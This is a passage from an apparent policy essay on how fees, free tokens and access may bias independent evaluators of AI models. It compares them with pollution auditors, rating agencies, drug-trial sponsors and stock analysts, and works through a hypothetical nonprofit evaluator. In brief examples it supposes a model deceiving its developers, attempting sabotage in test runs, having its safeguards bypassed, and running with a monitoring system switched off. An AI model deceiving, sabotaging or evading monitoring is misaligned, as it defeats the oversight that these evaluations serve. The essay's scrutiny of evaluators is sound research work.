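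Ohio is considering a stronger incentive in House Bill 628, which would create a rebuttable presumption against liability when a verified AI system causes injury or property damage. Licensing and verification would both be voluntary, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. A House committee heard testimony on 3 and 11 March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*, and Kalkar and colleagues, writing after California's law had passed, still listed the bill as a proposal. In a fiscal note, the Legislative Service Commission expected the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term because the technology is new.

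Even so, the protection could be valuable to a large developer. If a company sees a 2% chance of losing a $2 billion lawsuit, its expected loss is $40 million. A presumption that halved that chance would be worth $20 million, possibly many times the price of verification. The company would have a strong reason to get verified, as the bill's supporters intend, but nearly as strong a reason to choose the most lenient verifier. Ohio's attorney general could revoke a verifier's licence, but only after finding out that its standards had slipped.

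A presumption of this kind makes sense only if verification is good evidence that a system is safe or that its developer was careful. Kalkar and colleagues favour independent verification but write that much of the knowledge and structure it needs does not yet exist. Until it does, California's rule seems better, because a court can decide how much weight to give an audit based on how thorough it was.

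## Evidence from other fields on whether payment and access change findings

No published study appears to compare AI evaluators' findings by who paid them or how much access they had. Kalkar and colleagues list when and how evaluators can be swayed as an open research question. Worries about fees, free tokens and revocable access therefore rest partly on reasoning about incentives and partly on evidence from other fields.

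### The little that exists for AI

The closest data on AI models come from public benchmark scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Different organisations' scores could be compared in 181 groups of results, and they differed by more than 5% in 94 of those groups. Some of that disagreement is surely due to chance or different test settings, and the paper did not sort the results by payment or access. The settings are also hard to check. For 180 pairs with scores from both a developer and an outsider, the developers gave none of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

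*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares AI papers by funding, but it measures how often other researchers cite them, not whether their findings favour the funder.

*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, a medical review, pools studies of software that looks for broken bones in medical images and compares the results by funding. The software detected 94% of fractures in four industry-funded studies and 89% in 11 other studies. But it correctly cleared 86% of patients without a fracture in the industry-funded studies, compared with 90% in the others. The margins of error overlap, and software set to flag more images as suspicious would produce the same pattern, so the comparison gives little sign of bias in either direction.

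Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI agents played the model developers, funders and regulator. In one version the evaluator was a business, and developers that paid it could submit several entries and learn early how it would score a new benchmark. The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction grew by about 0.01 in both runs, on typical scores of around 0.7. There were only two runs, and the researchers built the paying developers' advantages into the model, so the result is a reason to look for the effect in real markets but not evidence that it exists there.

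It would be hard to study properly whether payment and access change the findings of AI evaluations. Medical researchers can compare thousands of drug trials because, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains, most trial reports declare who paid. Contracts between AI companies and evaluators are mostly confidential, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. Only evaluators the company has invited can test an unreleased model, so there is also no natural comparison group.

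### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence from another field is an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, each plant there with a high potential to pollute has had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. The auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollution and send their report to the plant and the state regulator.

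The scheme had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

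Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued to hire its own auditors. For the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
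- They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit, while plants in the ordinary group reported paying about 24,000.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that such checks could happen.
- In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

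Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

The ordinary audit system was badly corrupted. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. A reading just inside the limit presumably attracts less attention than a suspiciously low one. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

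Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors were still not completely honest, since 39% of their particle readings were just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants that researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

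The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed because the reductions came from the worst polluters, for whom the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

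#### Why the trial cannot say which change worked

Every plant in the reformed group received all the changes, so the trial measured only their combined effect. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed several groups with different combinations of changes, and they had too few plants for that.

The changes probably also depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody checked them. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business even with some checking. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking any readings.

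Two results hint at the effects of individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have changed at that point. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent surprise check on their work at one. This suggests that checking helps by itself, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

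A central fund for AI evaluation would reproduce only one part of the package tested in the trial. We cannot tell from the results whether such a fund would help if companies could still choose their evaluators and nobody repeated the tests.

#### How far Gujarat resembles AI testing

AI evaluation most resembles the Gujarat audits when an AI company selects and pays its own evaluator, as Anthropic did with Accenture and as the signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to do with external auditors. Such an evaluator has the same reason to please its client as the Gujarat auditors had.

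But pollution auditors measure a quantity that another laboratory can measure again, and the law sets a limit on it. An AI evaluator may have to judge whether a model would deceive its developers in a situation that nobody has tested. A second team could repeat some of the work, but there would often be no correct answer on which to base an accuracy bonus. Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. No evaluator's report on an AI model triggers anything comparable, so more truthful reports might change companies' behaviour less than they did in Gujarat.

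The scale of the fraud may not carry over to AI evaluation either. The Gujarat audits were cheap, routine documents that the regulator barely read, while researchers and journalists examine METR's reports closely. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may discipline auditors better in concentrated markets, but add that it has not been enough in the United States. The trial is good evidence that the payment system can corrupt findings and that reform can improve them, but its 80% reduction in false reports is not an estimate of what reform would achieve in AI evaluation.

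### Who pays for a bond rating

Fraud was easy to identify in Gujarat, but payment can also affect judgements that have no exact answer. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged investors, who wanted accurate warnings, but later began charging bond issuers, who want high ratings. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

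Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy that made all bonds safer should have raised both agencies' ratings, so they cannot easily explain why S&P caught up.

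Ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a category, which cut the interest rate on a typical bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The rise occurred only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the conflict of interest caused it.

Alternatively, issuers may have given S&P better information once they became its clients, which could have made the higher ratings more accurate. The effect was concentrated among the most conflicted bonds, which counts against this explanation, but a comparison with Moody's cannot settle it, because Moody's was also charging issuers and may have been too generous. Default rates would be a better test. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with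 a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed this, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

Bias can remain even when the people who use a rating pay for it. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors face rules that make low-rated bonds costly to hold, so a generous rating lowers their cost of holding high-yielding bonds. AI evaluators funded by donations could have a similar problem.

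Rating agencies resemble evaluators that sell a judgement to the party they judge and hope to sell it another one next year. The S&P study is especially relevant because the firm kept doing the same job and only the payer changed. But a rating is a single grade on a familiar scale, so researchers can detect a shift of a fifth of a category across many bonds. Evaluators publish a few long reports about very different models, so a similar shift in their wording would be almost impossible to detect.

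### Industry-sponsored drug and device studies

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on funding and findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions overall (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would.

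Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It included only four papers on harmful side effects, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most standard measures of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). A reader who checked only the method could therefore miss the bias. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias, according to the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017).

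The comparison is not "definitive", because nobody assigned sponsors at random. Manufacturers may sponsor more trials of products they have good reason to expect to work, which would raise their success rate even if every trial were fair. They can also choose a question or a comparison treatment that suits their product, or leave disappointing studies unpublished. A misleading choice of question would be a bias even if every number in the report were correct. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain by the choice of products, because it concerns how researchers described their results.

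A drug company that sponsors a trial often designs it and may employ some of its authors, so the closest parallel in AI is a company's tests of its own models. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference may reflect closer industry involvement, though the same rival explanations apply. It is still a reason to be cautious about applying Cochrane's figures to an independent evaluator that takes a fee and runs its own tests.

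Two of the mechanisms from other fields apply well to AI evaluation. A company has some influence over the question being studied if it gives evaluators only a narrow assignment, as OpenAI does with its embedded assessors. Evaluators also have to summarize mixed results in a statement about risk, and it was at this step that the conclusions of sponsored drug studies diverged from their data.

### Stock analysts who lose access

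None of this research directly studies an evaluator that takes no money but needs an invitation. The closest parallel is the stock analyst, who forecasts a company's profits and advises investors whether to buy or sell its shares. Talking to the company's managers helps analysts make better forecasts, and managers prefer to talk to analysts who recommend buying.

Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, tested whether managers act on that preference. They could not observe private conversations, so they used the relative accuracy of each analyst's profit forecasts as a sign of how much the analyst was learning. Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations then improved more than those who issued less favourable ones. The pattern held only until 2000, when a US rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure, barred companies from giving important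 information to selected analysts. This makes private information from managers a more convincing explanation than a difference in skill.

Analysts' access to management can also vary on the public calls where companies discuss their results. *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (William Mayew, 2008) found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company became less likely to ask one, although the drop was smaller for prestigious analysts. Transcripts do not show who was waiting to speak, so some critics may have lost interest in asking rather than been passed over.

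The analyst studies support the earlier model of repeated dealings with evidence that companies sometimes reward outsiders who view them favourably with access, even without a contract or an explicit threat. They do not show that analysts softened their recommendations in response. Mayew's finding about prestige fits METR's experience with Anthropic, but it is less reassuring for small evaluators.

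Losing access would usually hurt an evaluator more than an analyst. An analyst whom managers ignore can still read the company's accounts and publish a forecast, but an evaluator without access cannot test an unreleased model. However, a company would find it harder to exclude a well-known evaluator without drawing comment than to ignore one of dozens of analysts. The legal remedy of giving every investor the same profit figures would be hard to copy, because companies cannot safely give everyone an unreleased model and its training records.

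### How honest people can produce biased findings

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known they were doing so. Most people who worry about AI evaluators are not accusing them of deliberate fabrication, but experiments on judgement suggest that payment can bias a report even when its author is sincere.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) gave participants the same information about a fictional company and asked what it was worth. Some played auditors for a buyer of the company and others played auditors for the seller. The seller's auditors publicly put the value higher. The researchers then asked for private estimates and offered a reward for matching an impartial valuation, so nobody had a reason to please the client. The private estimates still leaned towards the client's side, which suggests that the participants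 believed their own biased figures.

Professional training may not prevent people from favoring whoever pays them. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which working auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for another firm that did business with it. This difference appeared even though the money was imaginary and the auditors had no long relationship with the company to protect.

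The usual explanation is that people scrutinise unwelcome evidence more than welcome evidence. Suppose a team runs a model 1,000 times and finds 6 clear attempts to sabotage a task, plus 14 odd cases that could be sabotage or clumsiness. A tester who hopes the model is safe might look for an innocent reading of each odd case and count only 3 as sabotage, for a total rate of 0.9%. A tester who expects trouble might count 11, for a total of 1.7%. Both could defend every decision, and neither would feel pressured by the fee.

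Participants in these experiments judged ambiguous evidence, as AI evaluators do, but they worked alone for a short time and risked little. An evaluator's staff can challenge one another, and some of them joined because they fear advanced AI, which may bias them in the opposite direction. So the experiments are better evidence that such bias can occur than of its size in a particular report.

The surprise checks and accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat work well on auditors who know the truth and misreport it. But in the valuation experiment, rewards for accuracy came too late, after participants had already read the information from their client's point of view. Duflo and colleagues presented the Gujarat trial partly as a test of whether auditors' ties to clients would withstand better incentives, and those ties largely did not. However, from the start, the trial also prevented plants from choosing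 their auditors, so it does not show that penalties for inaccuracy would be enough where the bias is unconscious.

Findings can favour a company even if its money biases no individual evaluator. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund researchers whose views and methods already suit them, without otherwise interfering in their work. If five competent evaluators sincerely disagree about how much evidence of danger should delay a release, and a company regularly invites the two with the highest thresholds, the published reports will be reassuring even though payment may not have changed anything in them. Comparing an evaluator's reports from before and after it took a fee would not reveal this selection. Detecting it would require knowing which evaluators the company considered and turned down, which companies do not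 normally publish.

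## Whether the rule for individuals fits organisations

The rule against undue inducement protects individuals from offers that lead them to act against their own interests. In AI evaluation, companies make many of their largest offers to organisations, but no published work seems to apply the rule to them. HHS's advisers limited their advice on payment to capable adults who decide for themselves, and noted that influencing people who decide for others, such as parents, raises further ethical concerns. The argument below, which applies the rule to organisations, is therefore original and has no official standing.

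Suppose a nonprofit evaluator called Larkfield has 20 staff and a yearly budget of $4 million. An AI company offers it $200,000, free API credits and six weeks with an unreleased model. In return, Larkfield will test the model for dangerous abilities and write a public report. The company may review the report before publication, ask for changes and remove confidential information.

### The offer, element by element

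HHS's advisers started from a three-part definition in the research-ethics literature. An excessive offer leads to poor judgement, which leads to a harmful decision that "seriously contravenes the decision-maker's interests or obligations". Emanuel's test is similar but considers only serious harm to the person who accepts. At Larkfield, different people receive the offer, judge it and live with the result, whereas in a drug trial one volunteer does all three.

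Larkfield's director signs the contract with the board's approval, and both have the authority to do so. But the contract also commits the five testers who will do the work and affects donors who gave money for independent testing. The people who will rely on the report have no part in the decision. Even if Larkfield consents freely, that consent comes from only a few of the people the contract affects.

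It is hard to say what would make the offer excessive. On Larkfield's budget, an employee costs about $3,850 a week including overheads, so five people for six weeks cost about $115,000. That leaves roughly $85,000 of the fee, or 2% of the yearly budget, a comfortable margin but unlikely to override a board's judgement. Credits that cover only this test leave Larkfield with nothing extra, but any left over for its other research would be a gift. The six weeks of access have no going rate, because nobody else can offer early use of this model.

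A larger offer may also improve the work. Larkfield can test more thoroughly in six weeks than in two, so capping what it may accept, as ethics boards cap payments, could produce a worse report. ACCA's *IESBA Handbook* (2025), which contains the international code of ethics for accountants, similarly warns that an accountant may struggle to do the job properly if the fee is too low.

Larkfield's judgement about the offer is probably better protected than a volunteer's, because its board has several members and it can pay a lawyer to read the contract. That protection can be weak in an organisation of 20 people, though, especially if the founder is eager to see the model and the company wants an answer by Friday. HHS's advisers recommended giving volunteers time to talk to people they trust, and asking them to consider what they might later regret giving up for a benefit now. Both measures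 would suit a small board too.

However, the public has more reason to worry about how Larkfield decides, weeks later, to describe what it found. The rule against undue inducement applies to the decision to take part, and how well that decision was made is a poor guide to the quality of the findings. Even if the board considered the offer with great care, the testers could still give the company the benefit of every doubt. A director who signed in haste might still publish an impartial report.

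The last element, harm, causes the most trouble. Suppose that in the fifth week the testers find a way around the model's safeguards that works about one time in ten, and the company's reviewers ask Larkfield to call it "rare and hard to reproduce". Suppose also that the softer wording creates a 1-in-100 chance of an incident that would cost outsiders $50 million and Larkfield perhaps $2 million in lost donations. The expected loss is then $500,000 for outsiders and $20,000 for Larkfield. If keeping the company's goodwill is worth $100,000 to Larkfield, it gains an expected $80,000 by softening the report.

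The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most of the harm falls on other people. Larkfield has not misjudged its financial interests, and the offer has served them well, so on Emanuel's test there is no undue inducement. Helping the board to judge those interests better would not protect anyone else, because a better adviser might confirm that the softer wording is more profitable. The test leaves out the users, insurers, investors and policymakers who, as Brundage and colleagues point out, bear the consequences of AI systems that they can do little to scrutinise or contest.

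### Dependence, threats and pressure on staff

Some philosophers define undue inducement differently. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* argues that an offer nobody misjudges can still be undue if people who do not want to take part find it irresistible. On this view, the offer is wrong because it overrides someone's will, regardless of who suffers harm.

Larkfield could plausibly be in that position. Suppose it has always refused to let companies review its reports, but two of its three research programmes need unreleased models and only one company is offering one. The board would have to lay off six people if it declined the offer, so it accepts terms it would normally reject. An offer might reasonably count as irresistible to an organisation if refusing it would force the organisation to close or badly damage it, even though a board cannot feel temptation as a person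 does. By that measure, the same $200,000 could be irresistible to an evaluator with three months' cash but easy for METR to refuse.

HHS's advisers would probably not call this undue influence, since they accepted that a volunteer who understands a study may join it because she needs the money. The same reasoning seems right for Larkfield's consent. But if the company knows that Larkfield cannot afford to refuse, it can ask for a longer review next year and a narrower assignment the year after, and each change may be small enough for the board to accept. Dependence therefore affects the terms an evaluator can negotiate and how much trust its reports deserve, whether or not its consent is valid.

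Dependence also makes threats more effective. *Payment in challenge studies*, an article on trials that deliberately infect volunteers, uses the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test of coercion. Under this test, a proposal is coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying.

Suppose the company tells Larkfield in the fourth week to drop a finding or lose the remaining two weeks of access. The contract promised six weeks, so losing two would leave Larkfield worse off than it was entitled to be. If Larkfield had no other way to finish the test, the threat would meet both parts of Wertheimer's definition. But if the company says only that it will not invite Larkfield back next year, it is withholding something it never owed. That is probably not coercion, although losing a year of access could harm Larkfield far more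 than losing two weeks.

The people who work at Larkfield may have less freedom than Larkfield itself. The test plan might require someone to spend three weeks drawing violent material out of the model. A tester in her first job may dislike the idea but want a named credit on the report, and she may not want to hold up the project. The offer puts pressure on her to agree, even though she receives none of the $200,000. *Get the Consent* describes a similar problem in medical research, where pressure on a hospital to enrol enough children in a trial may influence its staff much as a financial reward for recruitment would.

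The research-ethics idea fits this tester well because she is an individual who may misjudge how the work will affect her and who will bear much of the harm. Even though Larkfield's board has already accepted the contract, she needs the same frank description of the material and the same freedom to refuse that a freelance red-teamer needs.

### An AI company deciding whether to be tested

The same elements apply when the company receives the offer. Suppose a state government wants the company to let Larkfield test its model. The state offers the legal presumption of due care that Ohio is considering, and Larkfield adds the right to redact the report and to leave silently. The company's board makes the decision, with far more legal help than Larkfield's board has.

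In the earlier example of a $2 billion lawsuit, the presumption was worth $20 million to the company, 100 times the cost of a $200,000 test. An ethics board would look closely at a study that paid volunteers 100 times what their time was worth, in case the money stopped them thinking about the risks. But the size of the company's reward gives little reason to think that the company is making a mistake. It might underestimate what the testers will find or how much a leaked trade secret would cost, but it employs people to estimate such things.

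If the offer is too generous, the harm falls on injured people and on readers of the report, who never agreed to it. So undue inducement fails as a test of offers to companies for the same reason it fails for evaluators. Dependence is also usually a weaker concern, because a large developer can refuse a voluntary test and still sell its products. It might matter more to a start-up that could not win government contracts without a certificate.

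### Conflict of interest

Some standards in other fields start from the people who rely on a judgement. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) describes a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest may "unduly" influence judgement about a primary one. For Larkfield, the primary interest is an accurate report. The secondary interests include the fee, the credits, future access and recognition for testing an important model.

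In research ethics, "unduly" describes an offer that distorts someone's decision to take part, whereas the Institute used it about the weight that a secondary interest has in professional work. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* explains that conflicts of interest are a problem for people who make expert judgements on behalf of others. The Institute's standard therefore answers whether outsiders have reason to doubt Larkfield's findings, which undue inducement leaves open. They can have reason to doubt them even if the board chose wisely and the report is correct.

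Conflicts also vary in severity, which the Institute of Medicine assessed by how likely the secondary interest is to influence a decision and how serious the resulting harm could be. Influence is more likely when the interest is valuable, the relationship is long or close, and the professional has a lot of discretion. Larkfield's fee is only 5% of its budget, but Larkfield hopes to be invited back, and its testers have wide discretion over how to describe the way around the safeguards. The same fee would create a much milder conflict if Larkfield ran an automated test that anyone could repeat.

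Policies on conflicts of interest usually concentrate on money because it is easier to measure than other interests. An AI policy that did the same might cover the $200,000 but leave out the six weeks of access, which may be worth more to Larkfield. The Institute counted professional advancement and recognition as secondary interests, so its definition is broad enough to include access. But the definition does not help determine whether the company is treating Larkfield or its testers fairly.

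### Threats to an auditor's independence

Financial auditors use a more detailed version of the same idea. The code in ACCA's handbook lists five threats. A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could influence the accountant's judgement, and a familiarity threat when a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic. An intimidation threat arises when actual or perceived pressure could stop the accountant from acting objectively. The other two concern accountants who review their own earlier work or promote a client's position.

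Under this code, any fee that a client negotiates and pays creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat, even if the fee is not excessive. The auditor then considers whether a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the threat was acceptable. If not, the auditor has to remove the cause of the threat, add safeguards or give up the work.

Larkfield would do well on some of the factors in the code. Its fee does not depend on the result, and the company provides only a small share of its income. It would do worse on others, because no independent body set the fee or will review the quality of its work. The company's warning that it might not invite Larkfield back would count as an intimidation threat if it could deter the testers from being objective, though it is probably not coercion. The code is more useful here than Wertheimer's test, because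 readers of the report need to know about the pressure whether or not it wronged Larkfield.

The code also has a general rule on inducements, and it lists job opportunities and preferential treatment as examples. Accountants must refuse an inducement if they conclude that someone is offering it to influence them improperly, or if they think an informed outsider would probably conclude this. That rule would prohibit few offers in AI evaluation. The company may want Larkfield to find faults, and the six weeks of access are part of the job. But the code also requires accountants to consider threats to their objectivity when nobody has a bad motive, and AI evaluators should do the same. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026), from the accountancy institute for England and Wales, still requires accountants to identify threats and apply safeguards.

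Auditing standards address the practical question of whether a firm can accept a job and still be independent enough for others to rely on its work. They also depend on a profession with regulators and agreed methods, which AI evaluation largely lacks. Larkfield could apply the outsider test, but it would be judging itself.

### Gatekeepers who admit a group to a trial

Medical researchers already have rules for people who make decisions on behalf of a group. In a cluster randomised trial, they assign whole schools, hospital wards or villages to different treatments, and often ask a head teacher or local leader for permission to include the group. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) limits what these gatekeepers may decide. They can give permission for an organisation to take part if their role gives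 them that authority and the members recognise it, but this does not replace the consent of individual participants. Ethics committees should also take special care over people who are less free to refuse because of their place in a hierarchy.

Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, describe a Canadian trial of an exercise programme in which head teachers enrolled their schools and class teachers then consented to the programme on their pupils' behalf, whether or not parents had agreed to let researchers evaluate their children. Gallo and colleagues think gatekeepers generally have no authority to give such consent. They would let a head teacher consider the school's own interests, such as staff time and cost, but they distinguish these from its members' interests. They also cite guidance from the UK's Medical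 Research Council, under which gatekeepers must act only in the group's interests, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any they cannot avoid.

Researchers do offer gatekeepers inducements. In *Influences on recruitment to randomised controlled trials in mental health settings*, a survey of research staff in England, 70 respondents (71.4%) agreed that incentives for gatekeepers improve recruitment. Many described bringing cakes or chocolates for clinical staff, and some suggested offering a part in publications. One respondent complained that financial incentives in commercial studies prevented referrals to studies that did not offer them. The survey recorded opinions, so it doesn't show how much incentives affected recruitment. A similar problem could arise in AI evaluation if a generous company kept Larkfield's five testers too busy to examine a competitor's more dangerous model.

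Larkfield's director is a gatekeeper for its staff. She can commit the organisation to the test, but her signature does not count as the young tester's agreement to work with violent material. She also cannot accept the company's redactions on behalf of the public, which has not given her that authority. These limits on whose agreement a gatekeeper can give help explain why Larkfield's consent cannot settle what the company owes to outsiders.

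The same limits are useful inside the AI company. Its board may allow Larkfield to interview engineers about a monitoring system that someone switched off, but each engineer has a career to protect. Weijer and colleagues advise researchers to warn professionals about career risks, including the risk that a study will expose negligence or incompetence, and generally to keep data on their performance within the research team. Larkfield could give the same warning, but it could not promise full confidentiality, because the public may need to know that the system was off. The Ottawa Statement offers little help with that conflict because it was written for health research. It is also due for revision, and *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Mitchell, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviews its omissions in preparation.

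The standards often disagree when one detail of Larkfield's case changes:

| What happens | Undue inducement | Conflict of interest | Threats to independence | Limits on gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board studies the contract for a month and accepts | No | Yes | Self-interest, perhaps intimidation | The board can commit Larkfield but cannot consent for testers |
| The director signs overnight without reading the contract | Possibly, if the terms harm Larkfield | No change | No change | The director may have neglected the group's interests |
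| The company pays no fee but controls future access | Only if the offer is irresistible | Yes, though a policy on money may miss it | Self-interest, perhaps intimidation | No change |
| The company threatens to end the test early over a finding | No, but probably coercion | More severe | Intimidation | Little guidance |
| Larkfield assigns violent material to a reluctant tester | Possibly, for the tester | Little guidance | Little guidance | The tester must decide for herself |

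### Whether to keep the research-ethics idea

Supporters of applying the idea of undue inducement to organisations could point to the word "obligations" in the definition that HHS's advisers quoted. Larkfield owes its donors and readers an honest report, so an offer that led it to break that duty might be undue even if Larkfield profited. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* also counts an incentive as wrongful if it prompts people to act "in a manner that they ought not". On this broader reading, harm to outsiders would matter.

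The research rule also places a duty on whoever makes the offer, whereas policies on conflicts of interest mostly require the recipient to disclose or avoid a tie. That is an advantage when a large AI company makes an offer to an organisation with 20 employees, such as Larkfield. The company writes the first draft of the contract and sets the deadline, so it can do more than Larkfield to make the offer fair.

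The broader reading can be applied only once someone has established what Larkfield's obligations are and when money threatens them, and the standards on conflicts of interest and auditing already cover much of that. The definition would also still require poor judgement at the time of the offer, so it would not cover a case in which Larkfield decided carefully to accept and then wrote a misleading report.

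Extending the term to organisations could also mislead the public. An evaluator could truthfully announce that nobody had unduly induced it to take part, and readers might take this as evidence that its findings were impartial. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* argues that regulators should reconsider limits on incentives for individuals, unless field experiments give drastically different results from its own. Such limits would be even harder to justify for evaluators, who need money and access to test well.

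The case for dropping the term for organisations is stronger, though the term should still apply to individual testers. For organisations, the duty on whoever makes the offer is worth keeping under another name. An AI company could meet that duty by giving Larkfield's board a month to consider the contract and promising not to cut the test short over a finding. The company would still have to deal with a conflict of interest, because Larkfield would be judging its product while wanting its money and access again.

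## Disclosure, recusal and contract terms

An evaluator can handle a conflict of interest by disclosing it, keeping the affected person away from the work, or refusing the tie that would create it. AI evaluators have relied mostly on disclosure. Their main written standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves.

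### The clauses on control, equity and employment

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company whose system is being tested has not exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. An ordinary fee does not amount to control. Larkfield, the hypothetical evaluator with a $4 million budget, could presumably take $200,000 from an AI company and still comply. If that company supplied 60% of Larkfield's income, Larkfield would have to decide whether this counted as financial control, even if the company had no seat on its board.

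Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The third numbered item under this requirement covers equity, including a stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. The fifth covers staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", and the checklist at the end of the document repeats it as a question.

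An evaluator that the tested company controls fails the standard whatever it discloses, but an evaluator with a conflict of interest can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing the conflict, even if it is serious.

### METR's answers for its November assessment

In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time. He found this in the assessment, where METR had listed it among its disclosures about process.

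The checklist answer is easier to interpret alongside what METR disclosed elsewhere:

| Matter | METR's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Staff working for Anthropic or a direct competitor at the same time | No |
| Staff discussing a job with Anthropic | One evaluator |
| Payment from Anthropic for the assessment | None |
| Free tokens from Anthropic | Yes |
| METR's general funding | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office |
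| Anthropic's control over publication | A right to redact non-public information, which it used |

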